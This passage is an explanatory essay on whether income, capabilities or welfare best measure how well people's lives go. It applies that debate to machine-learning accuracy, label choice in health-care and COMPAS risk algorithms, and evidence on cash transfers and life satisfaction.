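People have countless capabilities, and expanding some of them would not improve anyone's life. Ratti and Graves give the example of the capability to become a hitman. A usable measure therefore needs either a list of the capabilities that matter or a way of drawing one up.

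Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which means being able to reflect on and plan one's own life; affiliation with other people; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She thinks the government's task is to bring every citizen up to a threshold in each of them, though Ratti and Graves observe that it is unclear where the threshold lies. Sen has repeatedly declined to give a list and would leave the choice to public discussion among the people affected. Anderson would include whatever people need to function as equal citizens in a democracy.

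Rawls could object that a list like this imposes one idea of the good life. Nussbaum answers that governments should secure the freedoms on the list and leave people to decide whether to use them. Someone who works every weekend because they love their job has not lost the capability for play, while someone who would lose their job by refusing to work weekends may have. This meets much of the objection, because nearly everyone could use the ten capabilities, even if they want very different lives. But someone still has to decide that these ten matter more than others.

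Anderson adds that some injustices are not shortages of goods. Her examples, as Lundgard reports them, include segregation, stigma and shunning. If colleagues avoid a disabled employee, raising that employee's pay will not make them stop. Compensation may make matters worse if it suggests that disabled people are pitiful.

Rawls has a partial reply, because his list includes the social bases of self-respect. But these consist largely of how people treat one another, and a government cannot redistribute them as it can money. By including them, Rawls already goes some way beyond measuring what people possess.

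### Pogge's defence of resources

Thomas Pogge complains in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* that Sen and Nussbaum sometimes compare a sophisticated capability theory with a crude resourcist one that counts only income. A better resourcist theory can allow for many of the differences that Sen lists. For example, a resourcist can treat crime as a threat to people's basic liberties and say that a food ration large enough for one adult is not enough for a pregnant woman.

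Pogge admits that resourcists have neglected climate, but thinks they can correct this without changing their approach. Someone who earns $900 a month selling fast food in San Diego is better off than someone who earns $910 for the same work in Alaska, because the Alaskan worker has to spend more than the extra $10 on heating and warm clothes. A resourcist can subtract from the Alaskan worker's income what people normally need to spend to live and work there.

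Pogge also denies that freedom distinguishes the two approaches. Resourcists, too, look at what people have access to, and a rich person who fasts has access to plenty of food. The fasting example therefore counts against measuring functionings but not against measuring resources.

Another of Sen's examples is a family that gives its daughters less than its sons. Household income does not show this, but the girls' rates of malnutrition and death do. Pogge accepts that such figures may be the best evidence, but a resourcist can still say that the injustice consists in the girls' smaller share of the family's resources. On this view, functionings such as health are a proxy for resources, which are what matter for justice.

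After these adjustments, the main remaining disagreement is about differences in people's bodies and minds. Resourcists value goods by what human beings normally need, and capability theorists by what each person needs. Pogge thinks the second approach can mark people as inferior. He argues that most of the world's women suffer because laws and customs exclude them, and that they can demand equal treatment. Asking instead for compensation for special needs would suggest that women are naturally worse endowed than men, and would invite men to claim extra for their larger bodies and shorter lives.

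Pogge would base disabled people's claims on unequal treatment instead of a defect in the person. He would argue that traffic lights without sound suit most people better than they suit blind people, so a society that installs them is treating blind people worse and owes them something in return, such as free guide dogs.

This wording is more respectful, but it relies on information about capabilities. The lights are the same for everyone, and we can tell that they favour sighted people only by asking who can cross safely. Capability theorists do not have to call blindness a defect either. Whether someone can cross safely depends on both the person and the crossing, and lights that beep would let blind people cross safely without compensating anyone. Anderson has defended the approach against the charge of stigma and, according to a summary on the Diversity Reading List, argues that it deals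 better than resourcism with discrimination against disabled people.

Resourcists have a stronger objection when they say that capabilities are hard to verify. Ana's payslip shows her income, but her freedom to go out consists partly of trips she could have taken and did not. Anderson answers that capabilities, unlike satisfaction, are objective, so they can serve as a public standard. An inspector can check which buses have ramps. It is harder to judge whether someone who can travel but not read is worse off than someone who can read but not travel, and a government that gives priority to the worst off has to make that comparison.

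Lundgard reports two more replies. One is to accept a measure that the public can only partly check, if it does more to improve people's lives. The other is to let the public choose the measure democratically. A democratic choice would give citizens a reason to accept the measure, but it would not help an official or an applicant check a particular result.

### Lundgard's comparison of accuracy with income

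Lundgard extends this debate to machine learning. Income can be expressed as a single number, which makes it easy to compare and check. But it is a means, so it can rise without improving a person's life. Lundgard argues that the same is true of accuracy, and that accuracy, like income, therefore passes the test of publicity but fails the test of sensitivity.

| | Can be a single number? | Counts a means? | Sensitive to people's differences? | Can the public check it? |
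|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource measures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machine-learning measures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capability measures | No | No | Yes | Yes? |
| Welfare measures | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The question mark is Lundgard's and reflects doubt about how capability measures would work in practice. The answers for welfare come from a note to the table.

Lundgard claims that accuracy resembles resources, but not that they are the same kind of thing. Rawls's list of primary goods includes much that income leaves out. Lundgard argues that if even this list is too insensitive, the objection should apply much more strongly to accuracy.

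The first of two case studies is the hiring platform that sends extra tests to groups that employers have excluded. The number of tests each group receives is easy to count, and a test is a means to a job. But navigating a website can take longer with a screen reader, so a timed test partly measures how the site was built. Blind applicants who fail for this reason may never find out, and if the system is automated, they may have nobody to ask. Only 19 percent of disabled adults in the United States had a job in 2018, compared with 66 percent of other adults.

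The second case study is the predictive text method of Hashimoto and colleagues, which treats accuracy as a resource and improves it for the worst-served users. Lundgard objects that accuracy is only a means to an enjoyable conversation. Speakers of African-American English might welcome better predictions, since phones often mark their words as misspelled. But they might also find the suggestions stereotyping, particularly if they use the dialect to express solidarity and defy mainstream norms. The researchers did not ask the online workers who tested the method whether they spoke the dialect, so the workers' ratings don't show how its speakers would feel.

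Researchers on algorithmic fairness often separate harms of allocation, where people receive too little of something, from harms of representation, such as stereotyping and disrespect. Lundgard thinks that the two reinforce each other and that the predictive text method is an attempt to fix a harm of representation by reallocating accuracy.

Lundgard does not blame Rawls for the result. Rawls designed his principle about the worst off for the main institutions of a society, and it applies only after everyone has equal liberties and fair opportunities. Hashimoto and colleagues instead applied it to a phone app, with accuracy in place of primary goods.

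Lundgard gives a clearer example in a note. Facial recognition often makes more mistakes with minority faces, and engineers could make its accuracy more equal. But if the police use it mainly to watch those minorities, better recognition may leave them worse off.

### How far the comparison holds

Lundgard says it is not entirely clear whether people can possess accuracy. People own their salaries and can save them, spend them or give them away. They cannot do this with an accuracy of 80 percent, which describes a model's results for a whole group. Each member of the group gets either a right or a wrong prediction.

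Income and accuracy also differ in who can use them. Income is useful to the person who has it, whatever they want to do, but a prediction about whether someone will repay a loan is useful to the bank, and the applicant may be better off if it is wrong. Accuracy is most like income in a product such as predictive text, where people use the predictions made for them. It is less like income in lending or policing, which strengthens the case against using it to measure how well a system treats people, because a higher income at least usually helps the person who receives it.

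The hiring example counts tests, which are opportunities and so resources in the ordinary sense. It doesn't involve accuracy, and checking accuracy might have revealed the problem. If the platform compared test results with later job performance, it could find that the test underrated blind applicants. It would need to know which applicants were blind, and some of those with low scores would have to be hired anyway.

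The table also casts doubt on the reason Lundgard gives for publicity. Welfare can be a single number too, yet Lundgard says it fails the publicity test and passes the sensitivity test. Equivalent income is also a single number that responds to a person's health but is hard to check. Whether the public can check a number depends on access to the information behind it. Anyone can calculate a model's accuracy on a published dataset, but a jobseeker can't calculate the accuracy of a company's model if the company keeps its predictions and outcomes secret.

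Defenders of calibrated risk scores can reasonably reply to Lundgard that they don't use the score to measure how well off anyone is, and that they weigh benefits and harms only when they set the threshold. The objection therefore applies to the threshold, not the score. In the diabetes study by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, the threshold suited a typical patient, but a patient who could not afford treatment would gain much less from being invited for screening. Two patients with the same 2 percent risk can benefit very differently from that invitation, as Ana and Ben do from the same £60. Better calibration would not reveal this difference, but the clinic could ask patients whether they can afford treatment, and could help them pay.

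### Designing algorithms around capabilities

Lundgard's alternative is for developers to work with the people a system affects. The process, which draws on earlier work by Murphy and Gardoni, has five steps:

1. Choose the relevant capabilities together with the people affected.
2. Choose indicators for each capability, such as ratings, counts or written testimony.
3. Convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, unless it is better to leave it in words.
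4. Combine the indicators, for example by averaging them.
5. Redesign and test the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, then raise the minimum.

For the hiring platform, the capabilities might include being able to complete the test and to reach a human recruiter. For predictive text, they might include enjoying the conversation and being able to change or switch off the suggestions. Participants could also decide that nobody should build the system.

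Averaging capability scores can hide the problem the process is meant to find. If a blind applicant scores 0 for completing the test, 1 for reaching a recruiter and 1 for understanding the instructions, their average is 0.67. A sighted applicant who scores 1, 0.5 and 0.5 has the same average, but only the sighted applicant can finish the test. Lundgard says no single indicator should dominate. A minimum for each capability, as in Nussbaum's theory, would be safer than a minimum for the average.

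Lundgard acknowledges that the process has other weaknesses. Participants may disagree, or may undervalue things they have never been able to do. A company can invite people to meetings and then ignore them, which critics call "participatory theater". Consultation is also expensive, though Lundgard thinks the machine-learning industry can afford it.

London and Heidari set conditions that any AI system should meet. They start from Nussbaum's ten capabilities and a minimum level for each. They define a person's real freedom as the set of lives open to that person that are above the minimum in all ten. Their first condition is that a system must never leave someone who has at least one such life open to them with none. This doesn't protect people who are already below the minimum, so London and Heidari add that a system must not further restrict those people's access to basic capabilities.

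The second condition protects people's own plans. In a simplified case, a worker scores possible lives out of 10 for career and for family. She could have a life that scores 8 for career and 5 for family, or one that scores 5 and 8. Neither is better in both respects, so both count among her best options. Her employer then introduces scheduling software that improves the career-centred life to 9 and 5 but makes the family-centred one impossible. This breaks the condition, because no remaining option scores at least 5 for career and 8 for family.

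The software could forecast the employer's staffing needs perfectly and still violate the condition, so a test of its accuracy would miss the harm. But the condition is very demanding, since it would rule out the software even if the worker had always meant to put her career first and welcomed the change.

London and Heidari also distinguish weak from meaningful benefits. A voice-controlled speaker that plays music without a phone lets people do something new, but for most it is a minor convenience. A benefit is meaningful if it improves someone's basic capabilities or advances a plan they care about. A system that plans meals and tracks the shopping could let an older person whose memory is starting to fail keep living alone. Relying on the system also creates a new risk, because its faults can then leave the person unable to live alone.

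London and Heidari want their formulas to give engineers and ethicists a common vocabulary, not to become an automatic compliance test. Ratti and Graves, like *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), build on Nussbaum's version of the approach and suggest a more practical starting point. An auditor would work out which central capability a product's promised benefit should improve, then look at the conversion factors. For example, if the makers of an accurate tool for predicting the course of an illness promise better health, the auditor would ask whether patients can get the treatment it points to.

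## Whether more income makes lives go better

Someone's income can be a sign that their life is going well without being the cause. Good health, for example, may help people both earn more and enjoy life more. If people mainly want to earn more than their neighbours, economic growth that raises everyone's pay will please them much less than a pay rise that only they get. Researchers have therefore asked separately whether richer people are more satisfied, whether giving people money makes them more satisfied, and whether a country's average satisfaction rises as its economy grows.

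Most of the evidence consists of answers to survey questions, so it depends on those answers being roughly comparable.

### Richer and poorer people

Richer people are on average more satisfied with their lives. Economists usually relate satisfaction to the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with the same increase in satisfaction. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) estimated from several Swedish surveys that life satisfaction was 0.35 to 0.50 standard deviations higher for each one-unit increase in log income. A person with twice another's income would therefore be about 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations more satisfied, or roughly half to two thirds of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

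These figures also give a rough idea of how much of the variation in satisfaction income accounts for:

share of variation = (gradient × standard deviation of log income)²

Suppose the standard deviation of log income is 0.5, so that a household one standard deviation above the middle has about 65 percent more income than the middle household. Income then accounts for 3 to 6 percent of the variation in satisfaction. If one of two randomly chosen people had twice the income of the other, the richer person would be more satisfied only about 57 to 60 percent of the time. Some of the remaining variation is noise in people's answers, so the true relationship is probably a little stronger.

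Income can be a reasonable guide to the average satisfaction of large groups but a poor guide to how satisfied individuals are. An official who used low income to find the least satisfied people would miss most of them. This is a serious problem for a welfarist, but it matters much less to a resourcist, who thinks a cheerful person on a low income is still short of resources.

### The dispute over a plateau

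In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported on a Gallup survey that asked Americans to rate their lives and also asked about their recent emotions. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* summarises their finding that, above about $75,000 a year, people with more money rated their lives more highly but did not feel any better from day to day. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in data from people who had reported their feelings during the day.

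Kahneman, Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed the data together. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) describes their 2023 paper as finding that happiness rises steadily with log income on average, but levels off among the unhappiest 20 percent once household income passes $100,000. The earlier questions about emotions could distinguish unhappy people from everyone else but not happy people from very happy ones, so they mostly picked up the pattern among the unhappy.

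Arslan thinks the evidence for this reconciliation is thin. The three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 paper, adjusted for inflation, rather than estimating it from Killingsworth's data. They split the data there and fitted a separate line to each side, without requiring the two lines to meet. Among the unhappiest 15 percent, happiness then appears to jump at $100,000, which makes little sense if money is supposed to stop helping there.

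So there is good evidence against a general plateau and weaker evidence for one among the unhappiest people. Even the average relationship between income and happiness may depend on how researchers measure happiness. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites research that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. That research used the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe how they felt during particular activities. The lack of a relationship should trouble a hedonist more than someone who equates welfare with life satisfaction, since nobody in this dispute denies that richer people rate their lives more highly.

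### Lottery winners

Comparisons between rich and poor people can't show the effect of money, because the two groups differ in so many other ways. Lotteries come close to an experiment. Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and received 3,362 responses. They compared players within two groups where only chance determined who won more. In the first group, everyone had won a scratch card prize that took them onto a television show, where a second draw decided how much they got. In the second, the researchers matched people who had won at least a million kronor in a subscription lottery with non-winners of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets.

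The table gives the effect of winning $100,000 after tax. The last column compares this effect with the difference between richer and poorer Swedes, treating the prize as about $6,000 of income a year for 20 years.

| | Effect in standard deviations | 95 percent interval | Compared with the gap between richer and poorer people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.04 to 0.09 | About the same |
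| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.01 to 0.06 | About the same |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.01 to 0.04 | About a third |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.02 to 0.04 | About a third |

The effect on life satisfaction is only about 0.07 points on a 0-to-10 scale. But it is about as large as the difference in life satisfaction between richer and poorer people would predict, which suggests that much of that difference is due to money. Differences in happiness and mental health between the two groups seem to be due more to other things than to money.

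The effect of winning on life satisfaction showed no sign of fading, even among people who had won more than a decade earlier. That is evidence against the idea that people soon get used to having more money, although early and late winners may have differed in other ways. Most of the gain seems to come from people feeling better about their finances, because the effect shrank by 73 percent when the researchers held financial satisfaction constant.

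Lindqvist and colleagues also tested their result against Bond and Lang's objection that stretching a happiness scale can reverse a finding. The effect on life satisfaction would disappear only if the gap between the 0.1th and 1st percentiles were over 100 times as large as the gap between the 10th and the 99.9th. Few people would find such a scale plausible, so this finding is much more robust than those Bond and Lang criticised.

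The winners were mostly middle-aged or older people in a rich country with generous public services. The same money might do more for someone who can't afford food or medicine.

### Cash transfers in poorer countries

Governments and charities in poorer countries have given cash to millions of people, often in ways that let researchers measure the effects. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combined 45 studies of 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. After an average of two years, the transfers had raised happiness or life satisfaction by 0.13 standard deviations and improved mental health by 0.07. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.13 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

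Larger transfers had larger effects. McGuire and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling a household's income would improve mental health or satisfaction by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, according to Orkin and Ridley's *Psychology and Cash Transfers*. The gain would then shrink by about 0.02 a year and disappear after ten years. Few researchers have followed recipients for more than five years, so the estimates for the second half of that decade are mostly extrapolation.

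Recipients might exaggerate how well they are doing out of gratitude, or to keep the money coming. Orkin and Ridley find little sign of this. In one experiment, researchers told some people they expected them to report more depression and others less, but this made no difference to the answers. Two trials found no effect on cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, even though recipients said they felt better. But cortisol is an imperfect proxy for mental health. The evidence from suicide rates is harder to dismiss, as they fell by 18 percent when Indonesia introduced a cash programme and were 3 to 8 percent lower in Brazilian municipalities where more people received the Bolsa Família benefit.

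This is the best evidence that money improves the lives of poor people by the welfarist's own standard. The effect is still modest for such a large change in income, and the source of the income may matter too. Orkin and Ridley note that among refugees in Bangladesh with few chances to work, a paid job improved mental health four times as much as the same amount of money given without work. The two would look equal if we measured only income. A capability theorist would say the job also gave people something to do and a part in the life around them.

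### Two trials in the United States

American trials have been more disappointing. In one of the largest, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The recipients lived in Illinois and Texas and had an average household income of $29,000, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*.

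*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and in people's ability to afford food, but they did not last. Neither mental nor physical health was better after the first year, whether physical health was self-reported or measured by clinical tests. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, though. The trial began before Covid vaccines were widely available, and University of Chicago Urban Labs cautions that the pandemic may have affected how people behaved in the early years. But it affected both groups, so it can't easily explain why they ended up so similar.

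OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* describes other changes that a mental health questionnaire would miss. Recipients worked an average of 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. In the final year they were 14 percent more likely to have pursued education or training. They were also more likely to be looking for a job and to insist that it be interesting or meaningful. One recipient said the savings meant not having to take "a crappy job" just for the income.

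Whether these results count as an improvement depends on the measure. Because recipients and others in their households earned less, total household income rose by only about $6,100 a year, around half of what OpenResearch paid them. Measured by income, working fewer hours is a loss. A capability theorist would count it as a gain if people had wanted to work less and could not previously afford to. A welfarist who cares about mental health would see little lasting benefit. A resourcist could say that recipients had more money and more choice of occupation, both of which Rawls counts as primary goods, and that how they felt about it was their own responsibility.

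In the other trial, Baby's First Years, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line shortly after they gave birth. The mothers lived in four American metropolitan areas and joined between May 2018 and June 2019. The researchers gave some of the mothers $333 a month and the others $20. The larger sum was similar to what families might get from existing government programmes, according to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* reports that the researchers later extended the payments to 76 months.

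*Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers* (Magnuson, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) followed the families until the children were three. The larger payments reduced poverty, and mothers who received them spent more time on activities such as reading with their children. But these mothers did not report less hardship. If anything, they were slightly more distressed and less happy with their relationships, though most of these differences could be due to chance.

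A rough calculation shows that the trial could have missed a small benefit. The larger payment was worth about $3,800 a year more than the smaller one, or 17 percent of the mothers' average household income of $22,000. If doubling income improves mental health or satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, as in poorer countries, a 17 percent increase should improve it by about 0.05. With around 400 mothers in one group and 600 in the other, the margin of error is about 0.13 standard deviations either way. The trial is therefore evidence against a large benefit, but it can't distinguish a small one from none. Magnuson and colleagues likewise say they cannot rule out very small effects.

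The OpenResearch result is harder to explain. The same calculation predicts an improvement of about 0.1 standard deviations from the full payment, and about half that from the $6,100 by which household income actually rose. By the second year, Miller and colleagues could rule out even very small improvements in mental health. One possible reason is that people knew the payments would end after three years. Another is that money affects mental health less than it affects life satisfaction, which would fit both the Swedish results and those from poorer countries.

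A small payment can leave people feeling worse than no payment. Magnuson and colleagues describe an experiment during the pandemic in which people who had asked a charity for help received either nothing or a single payment of $500 or $2,000. Several months later, those who got money felt worse on some measures than those who got nothing. The experimenters thought the payments had been too small to meet people's needs.

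The latest result from Baby's First Years was published in September 2026 in *Effects of a randomized controlled trial of unconditional cash transfers*. Raffington, Willems and colleagues (2026) tested saliva from 735 of the children at age four for chemical changes to DNA that predict disease and early death in adults. By this measure, children in the higher-payment group were ageing more slowly, by 0.17 standard deviations (95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.32). The mothers showed no difference.

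This could be an early sign of better health, but the measure is a proxy that has rarely been used in young children. In the trial, it was not related to the children's body mass index, vocabulary or health as reported by their mothers. The larger payments have not detectably improved the children's language, social skills or general health either, although some benefits of growing up with more money may appear only later.

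### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness does not seem to rise as a country gets richer. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, note that this pattern, known as the Easterlin paradox, appears in recent surveys from most developed countries and from fast-growing ones such as India and Bangladesh. It does not appear in China or in Central and Eastern Europe.

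Easterlin's explanation is that people judge their incomes against a standard that rises along with everyone's income. A simple formula shows how this could work:

satisfaction = b × (ln(y) − a × ln(m))

Here y is a person's own income, m is the average income in their country, b is the strength of income's effect on satisfaction, and a is how much they compare themselves with others. If a is 1, doubling one person's income makes that person more satisfied, but doubling everyone's income changes nothing. If a is 0.5, doubling everyone's income raises each person's satisfaction half as much as doubling only their own would. Evidence from lotteries can't show how large a is, because a winner gets richer and also moves ahead of the neighbours.

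If Easterlin is right, a welfarist should care less about growth. Moving money from rich to poor could still raise total satisfaction.

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the paradox in 2008. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied than people in poorer ones, by about as much as comparisons of rich and poor people within a country would predict. They also argued that some of the flat trends were due to changes in the surveys. In Japan, for example, the wording of the question changed several times, and satisfaction rose with income during periods when the wording stayed the same. But they agreed that Americans had not become happier.

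Checking for changes in the surveys can also weaken the case for growth. In the American data that Prati and Senik assembled, the average rating rose from 6.58 in 1959 to 7.28 in 2008. Most of the increase came at points where one series of surveys replaced another, and no single series showed a clear trend.

More recent European evidence favours Stevenson and Wolfers. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a 2026 study of 33 countries, found that when a country's GDP rose, its people tended to report more life satisfaction and better daily feelings. It attributes weaker results in earlier research to surveys that measured emotions too crudely. The study does not claim that growth caused the improvement.

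### Whether people's use of the scale has changed

Flat averages could also mean that people have become more satisfied but now rate their lives against a higher standard. Respondents to the American surveys place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible life. Someone in 1959 might have imagined the best possible life as a house with a car and a television, while someone in 2008 probably imagined much more. A 7 in 2008 could therefore stand for a better life than a 7 in 1959.

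Prati and Senik call this rescaling and contrast it with the "hedonic treadmill". On the treadmill view, rising expectations cancel out the gain in satisfaction, whereas with rescaling the gain is real and rising expectations only change the number people choose to describe it. Both would produce the same flat line, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which is happening.

To estimate what rescaling would imply, Prati and Senik used a second question that asked people where they had stood on the ladder five years earlier. In 1959 Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average. In 1964 another sample rated their lives of five years before at only 5.92, which is 0.66 lower. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 of this gap to faulty memory, because people in a separate survey remembered their ratings from two weeks before as 0.12 lower than they had been. They attribute the other 0.54 to a change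 in the scale.

They then convert the 1964 rating of 6.81 to the 1959 scale in two ways. If the whole ladder has moved up, they add 0.54, which gives 7.35. If the bottom has stayed in place and the ladder has stretched, they multiply by 6.58/6.04, which gives about 7.42. They repeat this in five-year steps up to 2008 and find that satisfaction roughly doubled if the ladder moved, and rose to about two and a half times its 1959 level if it stretched. Over the same period, GDP per person nearly tripled.

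The corrections add up, and so would any repeated error about memory. If the ladder moved, it rose by 5.57 points over nine steps, or about 0.62 per step. A memory error of about 0.74 per step, instead of 0.12, would therefore cancel the whole correction. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 and still found that satisfaction had risen.

But they assume that people remember their life satisfaction from five years ago as accurately as from two weeks ago. In support, they show that people misremember their incomes by about the same amount on average after one year as after two. Life satisfaction may be different. Easterlin thought that people asked about their past happiness work out how they would feel now about what they used to earn, instead of recalling how they felt. This would matter much more over five years than over two weeks. Prati and Senik's own earlier paper, *Feeling Good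 Is Feeling Better*, also gives some reason for doubt. It used surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries and concluded that people tend to overstate how much their lives have improved. Happy people do this most, while unhappy people exaggerate how much their lives have got worse.

Rescaling is most convincing where the uncorrected ratings are hard to believe. Ukrainians gave their lives about the same average rating in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion, as in 2018. If their ratings meant the same thing in both years, the war had made little difference to how satisfied they were on average. After correcting for changes in how people used the scale, Prati and Senik found that satisfaction had fallen considerably. They also found that most people said what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed to some degree.

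Some rescaling probably happens, but it probably doesn't explain the whole American trend. Prati and Senik think both processes may be at work and don't estimate how much each contributes. For a welfarist, the balance between them determines whether GDP has been a fair or misleading proxy for welfare over the past half-century.

Capability theorists would count longer lives and more schooling as progress even if nobody felt better for them. An index that combines life expectancy, schooling, democracy and GDP per person rose by about 50 percent in the United States between 1959 and 2008. Resourcists consider higher incomes an improvement in themselves, though a follower of Rawls would want to know how much of the increase went to the people with the least, which a national average does not show.

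## Whether accurate predictions lead to better decisions about people

An accurate prediction can help people only if someone acts on it. Suppose a hospital wants to keep its sickest patients out of danger. It chooses a measure from its records to represent sickness, called the label, and trains a model to predict it. Staff then use the predictions to decide which patients a nurse will visit regularly, and the visits may or may not improve those patients' health.

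Engineers usually judge the model by its accuracy on cases they kept out of the training data. This accuracy can be high even if the label is a poor measure of sickness, the staff ignore the predictions, or the visits don't help.

### Predicting cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and a team of dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45 percent.

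The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The researchers compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
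| Chronic conditions at the cutoff for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients at the cutoff had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease.

The two findings are compatible because caring for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than caring for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as bias among doctors and patients' distrust of them. Even a perfect prediction of cost would have made Black patients look healthier than they were.

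To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. They then looked at the 3 percent of patients each model rated highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
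| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, so which model is more accurate depends on what the hospital wants to predict. Cost was a reasonable choice because the programme partly aims to save money, but avoidable cost would have suited that aim better. Such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like home care.

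The hospital's doctors could overrule the scores, but they corrected only a small part of the shortfall in Black patients. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. In a simulation that filled the same number of places, the share was 17.2 percent when patients were chosen by predicted cost and 29.2 percent when they were chosen by predicted illness.

The study's best-known figure is larger, an estimated rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the share of Black patients among those selected automatically if the bias were removed. The estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. It measures the size of the disparity rather than the effect of a new label.

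The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to train the algorithm to predict a measure that combined health with cost, using the same data and training method. Among patients with the same scores, the number of extra chronic conditions in Black patients fell by 84 percent, from 48,772 to 7,758. The remedy was to predict something closer to need, so the case is a weak argument against accurate prediction.

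The new label is still a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from extra care. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but a patient with two conditions that a nurse could help control may gain more than one with five untreatable conditions.

### Tests that could have exposed the problem

Jacobs and Wallach use this case to show how tests of construct validity can expose a bad label. Cost would probably pass the simplest one, face validity, which asks whether a measure looks plausible, since sick people do tend to cost more. It does badly on several others:

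- **Content validity** is the extent to which a measure captures the whole concept and nothing else. The cost of someone's care depends on their access to care as well as their health.
- **Discriminant validity** is poor if a measure picks up something it shouldn't. Only about 18 percent of the patients selected were Black, when Black Americans' worse average health would suggest a higher share.
- **Predictive validity** is the extent to which a measure predicts related things that nobody used to construct it. Patients with the same predicted cost should have been about equally ill, but they were not.

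Predictive validity is easy to confuse with test accuracy. Engineers measure test accuracy by checking a model against more examples of the label it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues tested predictive validity by checking a model against patients' diagnoses and blood tests.

Another test, convergent validity, checks whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same concept. It works only if those other measures are sound. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so the comparison could not have revealed that cost was the wrong thing to predict. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would similarly agree with other scores based on arrests.

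### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) cites evidence that the police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Estimates range from 9 percent more likely to more than twice as likely. Training a model on more arrests would make it better at predicting arrests but would not remove this bias.

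Cofone uses the example to challenge the common claim that making an algorithm fairer makes it less accurate. Suppose two groups of 100 defendants behave identically. In each group, 50 people have a long criminal record, and 30 of them reoffend. Of the other 50, 10 reoffend. The police catch 90 percent of the reoffenders in group A but only 50 percent in group B.

If more than half of people with long records are rearrested in group A but fewer than half are in group B, the most accurate way to predict rearrest is to rate people with long records as high risk only in group A. A fairer rule would treat them the same in both groups.

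| Who counts as high risk | Accuracy at predicting rearrest | Accuracy at predicting reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Long records in group A only | 74% | 65% |
| Long records in both groups | 64% | 70% |

The fairer rule is 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting the label, but 5 points more accurate at predicting what the court wants to know.

Cofone also draws on research showing that developers can usually find several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Developers may therefore be able to choose a fairer model with almost no loss of accuracy, even when the label is good.

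These arguments refute the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy, but calling the trade-off a "myth" goes too far. When the label is sound and groups differ in what they need, equalising error rates can lead to worse decisions, as Liang and Lu's example of two groups of patients showed. A biased label is also harder to correct in court than in the hospital, because the hospital had other records of its patients' health, while no court has a complete record of undetected crimes.

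### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

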